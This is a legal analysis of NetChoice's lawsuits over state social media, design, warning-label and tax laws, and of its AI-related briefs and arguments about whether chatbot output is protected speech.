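NetChoice lost at the emergency stage in Mississippi in August 2025, when the Supreme Court let the state enforce a law requiring age checks and parental consent. The law is named for a teenager who died by suicide after an online extortion scheme. In its *Response to Application* (2025), the state described the law as aimed at predators and argued that it warrants at most intermediate scrutiny. Justice Kavanaugh thought the law probably violates the First Amendment under the Court's precedents, but wrote that NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms justified emergency relief.

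NetChoice has done better in Arkansas and Louisiana. Judge Timothy Brooks permanently blocked Arkansas's 2023 law in March 2025. He accepted that unrestricted social media can harm minors, but still found the law unconstitutional. Arkansas passed new laws in 2025, and NetChoice has since won a preliminary injunction against one of them, Act 900. In Louisiana, NetChoice won another permanent injunction in December 2025.

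A judge in Virginia issued a preliminary injunction in February 2026 against a law that limits users under 16 to an hour a day on each platform unless a parent changes the limit. The judge said the question was whether the state had less restrictive options, not whether the limit would work. Virginia appealed within days.

Tennessee is an exception to the usual pattern because NetChoice lost there first. In June 2025, a trial judge refused to block the state's age-check and consent law. According to NetChoice's Litigation Center page as of 1 October 2026, the Sixth Circuit had vacated that refusal. Such a ruling normally sends NetChoice's request back to the trial judge and doesn't block the law by itself.

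### Feeds and design

California's SB 976 restricts personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. On 9 September 2025, the Ninth Circuit ruled largely against NetChoice in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. A central question, which *Moody* had left open, was whether personalised feeds express a platform's views. The judges thought some might and others might not, depending on each company's algorithm, so NetChoice lacked standing to bring an as-applied challenge to the feed rules. Its facial challenge to those rules also failed because it hadn't shown that most of the feeds covered were expressive.

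The judges also upheld a requirement for private default settings on minors' accounts. They declined to rule on the age-check provisions, which don't take effect until January 2027. They blocked the rule on "like" counts because they considered it content-based and thought California could have let users hide the counts.

NetChoice did better against Texas's HB 18, which required platforms to keep minors from seeing listed kinds of harmful material, such as posts promoting self-harm. A judge blocked that requirement in August 2024, and the Fifth Circuit has since upheld the injunction, according to NetChoice's Litigation Center page. The same court had let Mississippi enforce its law, but HB 18 directly required platforms to filter by content, so it is much harder to defend as a rule about product design.

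NetChoice is still having difficulty with its challenge to California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, which it filed before the Center existed. In a 2026 ruling, the Ninth Circuit criticised NetChoice for concentrating on social media companies and ignoring other services the provisions might affect. The Supreme Court had identified the same mistake in *Moody*, and Judge Newsom later found it in the Georgia case.

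In November 2026, NetChoice sued over New York's SAFE for Kids Act and a Vermont design code (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). New York's law restricts algorithmic feeds for minors much as SB 976 does. The Ninth Circuit's decision doesn't bind judges in New York, but the state will probably cite it, and NetChoice will need to explain better how its members' algorithms work.

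### Warning labels

States defend warning labels by comparing them to the ones on cigarettes. The Supreme Court lets governments require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell, and a US surgeon general has warned about social media and young people's mental health. NetChoice replies that the science is disputed and that states can publish their own messages without making websites do so.

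That argument has worked once so far. Colorado wanted platforms to show minors a notice about the effects of social media after an hour of use in a day, or when they were online late at night. A federal judge blocked the requirement in November 2025 as compelled speech.

In July 2026 NetChoice was arguing in federal court that Minnesota's law requiring a mental health warning at login turns companies into "mouthpieces" for the state (Law360, *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*). NetChoice has also sued California over a law that, from January 2027, will require a warning when a minor first opens an app each day and a longer one after three hours of use. On 13 November 2026 it challenged New York's warning-label law, S4505, again objecting to state-written messages (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*).

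The Ohio ruling on minors' rights should matter less in these cases, because when a state makes a company display a message, the company can object on its own behalf, without claiming to speak for its users.

### Taxes

NetChoice sued over Maryland's digital advertising tax in 2021 and partly won in August 2025, when a federal appeals court held that Maryland could not stop companies from telling customers on their bills that the tax had raised the price. In 2026 NetChoice announced that the Maryland Tax Court had struck down the tax itself. That court hears appeals from taxpayers, so the case was probably won by companies that had paid the tax rather than by NetChoice. By October 2026 NetChoice had filed two complaints against Illinois, one over a tax on social media users and the other over a tax on digital advertising.

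## What does Marchese argue in public, including about AI?

Marchese explained these lawsuits most fully in a January 2024 interview with First Amendment Watch, a news site based at New York University. The interview deals mostly with content moderation because the Supreme Court was due to hear the Florida and Texas cases the next month.

### The 2024 interview

Marchese began with the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. He said platforms removed Trump because they feared that Trump would post something inflammatory and that they would be blamed for hosting it. Florida and Texas responded by telling private companies, including ones as far from politics as Etsy, how to host and arrange speech. Marchese argued that this violated the companies' right to set their own editorial rules. He argued that it also violated users' rights, because the government was now deciding what they would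 experience on social media.

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had defended his state's law as a curb on censorship by people with a "Silicon Valley ideology". Marchese described himself as "right of center" and said he would probably have voted for DeSantis as the presidential nominee. He agreed that there should be a marketplace of ideas. But he said "the governor is not the board of directors", and he thought it was inconsistent for a governor who believes in limited government and private property to try to run that marketplace on other people's property.

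Property rights alone don't settle the matter, though. In *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980), the Supreme Court let California require a shopping mall to admit people collecting petition signatures. A platform with hundreds of millions of users looks at least as much like a mall as like a newspaper. Marchese argued that a state can't take over a business just because it has many users, but that doesn't really address *PruneYard*, where the owner kept the mall and only had to let some people in.

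His editorial argument is better. A site expresses something when it deletes Nazi posts, which the mall's owner didn't do by choosing who could come in. After oral argument at the Supreme Court, Marchese compared the platforms to Benjamin Franklin, whose newspapers the government couldn't have forced to print its preferred messages. Franklin had only a few pages to fill and could read everything he printed, so the comparison works only if someone who selects much more loosely is still an editor. The majority in *Moody* thought so, at least for the main feeds of the biggest platforms.

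Marchese also suggested that Florida could build its own social network, which would be bound by the First Amendment. If people preferred it, "competitive pressure" would push private companies toward similar rules. This is the weakest part of the interview. People join a network because their friends are already there, so a state site could fail even if most people liked its rules better. The First Amendment would also stop Florida from deleting a lot of lawful but vile speech that private sites remove, which would be unlikely to help it attract users. Marchese didn't discuss either problem. Still, platforms do change their rules without a law, as Twitter did when it became much more permissive after Elon Musk bought it in 2022.

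When Nikki Haley, DeSantis's rival for the Republican nomination, proposed identifying social media users, DeSantis replied that the founders wrote the Federalist Papers under pseudonyms. Marchese praised the reply and took it as a sign that lawmakers were starting to understand what their laws would do. About two months later, DeSantis signed HB 3, the children's social media law that one appeals judge thought would make adults identify themselves before speaking.

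A supporter of age checks could reply that a site can verify people's identities and still let them post under any name. Marchese didn't address this in the interview, but NetChoice has since answered it in court. A pseudonym gives less protection if someone else's database links it to a driving licence, and Sugue (2026), in *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*, reports that NetChoice's complaint cites lawmakers' concerns about identity-verification companies after reports of a breach that exposed large numbers of identity documents.

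Marchese discussed the later cases in March 2025 on Tech Policy Podcast's *Everything NetChoice*. The episode summary lists topics such as "Targeting social media = targeting the little guy" and age-gating as a "bad idea then; bad idea now", though these may well be the host's words. The podcast was a friendly venue for him. Its producer, TechFreedom, has received money from NetChoice, and NetChoice later hired Corbin Barthold, the podcast's host in those years.

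### Speaking for NetChoice

As director, Marchese often gave NetChoice's reaction to court rulings. On the day of the *Moody* decision, 1 July 2024, he said that "the Supreme Court agreed with all our First Amendment arguments", according to The Washington Times.

"All" is too strong. The majority accepted NetChoice's main argument about curated feeds, but it sent back the claim that both laws were invalid on their face. Techdirt also quotes Justice Kagan's careful wording that "some platforms, in at least some functions" are engaged in expression.

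Barthold (2026) relies heavily on *Moody* in *AI + 1A* but concedes in a footnote that the passage on feeds was "not necessary to the Court's ruling". Lawyers call such a passage dicta, and lower courts don't strictly have to follow it. Barthold adds, fairly, that a majority joined the passage to guide the lower courts. Marchese didn't hide the outcome, since his statement mentioned that the cases were going back to those courts.

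He made a similar claim in April 2025, when a trial judge permanently blocked Ohio's parental consent law. Marchese said the decision "confirms" websites' right to disseminate content and Americans' right to engage with protected speech online. The Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio 14 months later. Press statements issued on the day of a ruling usually make strong claims, including those from most state attorneys general.

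Taske now seems to do most of this work. When NetChoice sued Vermont in November 2026, he told reporters that the law "would actively prevent websites from using information to remove underage accounts". Marchese's known public statement from 2026 is about a new colleague rather than a case.

### AI: Marchese's own record

Nearly everything Marchese has said about AI in public comes from his mid-2026 statement welcoming Barthold as a fellow. He said Barthold's experience would be "invaluable" as NetChoice fights legal battles over online expression, "including the next generation of AI regulation". He didn't say which regulation he meant or what was wrong with it. His new post includes setting up the advisory councils, which will cover AI among other subjects. Marchese does not appear to have said anything in public about AI safety or catastrophic risk.

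NetChoice has said a great deal about AI, but through people other than Marchese. Patrick Hedger, its director of policy, and Amy Bos, its vice president of government affairs, speak on AI bills, and other lawyers signed the AI briefs. Marchese ran the Center when it filed several of those briefs and probably had some say in them, but nothing public shows how much.

### The briefs for Anthropic

In October 2023 a group of music publishers led by Concord sued Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, for training it on copyrighted song lyrics. The publishers asked a federal court in Tennessee for a preliminary injunction. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress filed an amicus brief opposing the injunction. They argued that the copyright questions were new, that other courts were already working through them, and that a judge should answer them only with full evidence and expert testimony. Speaking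 about the brief, Nicole Saad Bembridge, then the Center's associate director, warned that a "hasty ruling" would jeopardise the development of AI models.

The case later moved to California, where NetChoice filed again on 27 April 2026, this time on the merits. CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice, in their *Amicus Brief of CCIA, AI Progress & NetChoice* (2026), argue that training is fair use, the rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. The brief makes its case in three steps:

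1. Copyright exists to promote progress, and paying authors is a means to that end.
2. Training is "transformative", meaning that it uses the works for a new purpose. The developer copies lyrics to extract statistical patterns between words, and nobody reads or sings the copies.
3. Publishers can't count competition from new songs that don't infringe as a harm to their market. Copyright protects particular works and gives nobody a monopoly on songwriting.

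The groups point out that the film industry once expected home video to ruin it and then made a fortune from it. They also cite two 2025 decisions, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, as holding that training is fair use. *Kadrey* supports them less than that suggests. The judge ruled for Meta largely because the plaintiffs had produced too little evidence of harm, and he thought a flood of competing AI-written work could defeat fair use in many other cases. His reasoning is close to the theory the third step rejects.

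The Association of American Publishers and the Authors Guild back the music publishers. According to Publishers Weekly's *Publishers, Media Groups Back Concord Music Group's Suit Against Anthropic* (2026), they argue that the training isn't transformative and undercuts copyright holders who are now signing licensing deals with technology companies. The licensing point is hard to dismiss, because the more AI companies pay for training data, the harder it is to say that taking it for free costs the owners nothing.

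Two lawyers from the firm Wilson Sonsini signed the April brief, which lists nobody from NetChoice. In August 2026, CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice filed a very similar brief in another AI training case. NetChoice had also opposed a class action by book authors against Anthropic. MediaPost's *Silicon Valley, Digital Rights Groups Back Anthropic In Battle With Authors* quotes NetChoice's warning of "a template for similar massive copyright classes" against other AI developers. Some of those developers, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, are NetChoice members.

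### The brief against California's deepfake law

California's AB 2655 requires large platforms to find and then remove or label "materially deceptive" content about candidates, elected officials and election officials. Platforms have 72 hours to act and 36 hours to answer a user's report. X, the video site Rumble, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and others sued.

NetChoice (2025) filed a brief supporting them in the trial court on 27 March 2025, relying mainly on *Moody*. It argues that California was replacing each site's moderation policy with the state's, and that a compulsory label is compelled speech. It also points out that some altered video is useful, such as a clip that shows a candidate speaking in a voter's native language.

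The trial judge ruled that Section 230 overrides the law. The following January, California asked the Ninth Circuit to reinstate the law, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. On 18 March 2026 NetChoice (2026) filed a second brief, which leads with Section 230. California says platforms are liable only as distributors, like a bookshop that keeps selling a book after learning it is defamatory. NetChoice replies that distributors are one kind of publisher, as a federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* in 1997, and that Section 230 protects publishers.

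NetChoice also argues that, in practice, moderators facing a deadline and a possible lawsuit will delete borderline jokes rather than defend them, even though AB 2655 exempts parody and satire. It adds that anyone who dislikes a political video could use the reporting system to get it taken down. The argument is persuasive, but it does little to address the harm to a candidate shown in a convincing fake three days before an election, when a correction may reach few of the people who saw the video.

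Outside lawyers signed the 2025 brief, and the 2026 brief lists Taske and Kerry Maeve Sheehan of NetChoice with four lawyers from Lehotsky Keller Cohn. Marchese is not listed on either, although he was one of the lawyers on NetChoice and Chamber of Progress's 2023 brief about New York's online hate speech law. NetChoice states in both the 2025 and 2026 briefs that X, a NetChoice member, gave no money to prepare them.

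### Has the Center sued over an AI law?

NetChoice has apparently not yet challenged an AI law in court. The menu on its website listed 27 cases when Foster announced the New York warning-label suit on 13 November 2026. The cases concern social media, online marketplaces and taxes, and none of their titles refers to an AI law.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a NetChoice member, sued instead, challenging Colorado's SB 24-205, a law against "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems. NetChoice applauded the suit. Hedger said Colorado was forcing "ideological conformity" on developers, and NetChoice's statement cites *Moody* for the idea that every stage of AI development involves protected editorial judgment, a much broader claim than the Supreme Court made in that case.

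Otherwise, NetChoice is mostly still lobbying. NetChoice (2026) testified in April against a Minnesota bill that would make companies liable for what their chatbots produce, calling its standards vague and open to a First Amendment challenge. It made similar objections to a Connecticut bill. When a US Senate committee introduced the CHATBOT Act, Bos said in a NetChoice statement that the bill copied identity checks NetChoice had already fought in court. NetChoice usually sues after lobbying fails, so these bills are a reasonable guide to where its first AI lawsuit might come from.

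NetChoice (2026) has applied the same reasoning to the Trump administration, whose AI policy it generally praises. In July it commented on a Federal Trade Commission proposal to treat some undisclosed shaping of AI answers as deception. Hedger, who signed the comments, wrote that the First Amendment limits the Commission as strictly as it limits the states, and that officials may not judge a company's "ideological objectives". He also asked for a safe harbour for good-faith guardrails, so that a company wouldn't risk investigation because its model refuses to help with a cyberattack.

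### Would Moody protect what a chatbot writes?

*AI + 1A* is the most detailed version of the argument by anyone now at the Center. Barthold wrote it in March 2026, while still at TechFreedom, so it isn't NetChoice's position or Marchese's.

He relies on two rights, one of which belongs to the reader. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans send in a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold concludes that people have a right to receive information whatever its source, even if no human wrote it.

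The other right is editorial control, for which he uses *Moody*. An AI company chooses the training data, sets the goals of later training and decides what the model will refuse to say. Barthold considers these expressive choices, like those of a newspaper editor or a parade organiser. His best example is Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. People blamed Google, and Google changed the system. He argues that nobody would have cared if the output expressed nothing.

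In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida was less convinced that chatbot output is speech. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss it and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech".

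Conway only declined to decide, at an early stage, whether AI output is protected. The law firm Mintz (2025) made the ruling sound broader than it was by describing it as a ruling that AI output isn't protected. The case then settled without answering the question, as Lyons (2026) points out in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*. Lyons, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, thinks many chatbot outputs are protected because courts have required only communication and never a human author.

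Conway shared Justice Barrett's doubt that leaving decisions to an AI system counts as a human's expressive choice. Barthold answers that Jackson Pollock didn't know where every drop of paint would land. That is a good reply to the claim that a speaker must foresee each detail, but it works less well for chatbots. Pollock looked at the finished canvas before he showed it to anyone, while no one at an AI company reads a chatbot's reply before the user does.

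Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) sides with Conway in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*. He notes that *Moody* did not address feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour. Chatbots mainly respond to prompts, so he expects courts to treat them more like tools than speakers. He recommends compulsory accounts, age checks and parental controls, and thinks a law covering all chatbots would face only intermediate scrutiny.

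Thayer's reading of *Moody* has a gap, because a chatbot doesn't respond solely to its user. The company has also trained it to refuse some requests and to answer others in a certain way. Judge Hinkle has already treated a similar mix of user and company influence as protected in the Florida case. Thayer also argues that anonymity matters less with a chatbot, which he compares to a child's diary, because nobody is there to ostracise the writer. But an ID check on their diary would upset most people more than one on their public posts.

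The reader's right looks like the safer basis for protecting AI output, since it doesn't depend on finding an editor. It would still leave states some room to regulate, and Barthold himself accepts rules on data practices, cybersecurity and discriminatory hiring. He is dismissive of the possibility that a superhuman AI might try to harm people, calling it "such a speculative concern, it's hard to know what to do with it". He compares it to a Bond villain secretly taking over every newspaper, though he admits that some leaders in the field talk about AI killing everyone.

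AI companies that make the editorial argument may also lose the protection of Section 230. Once a company has called its chatbot's words its own editorial product in court, it will find it difficult to argue that they came from someone else.
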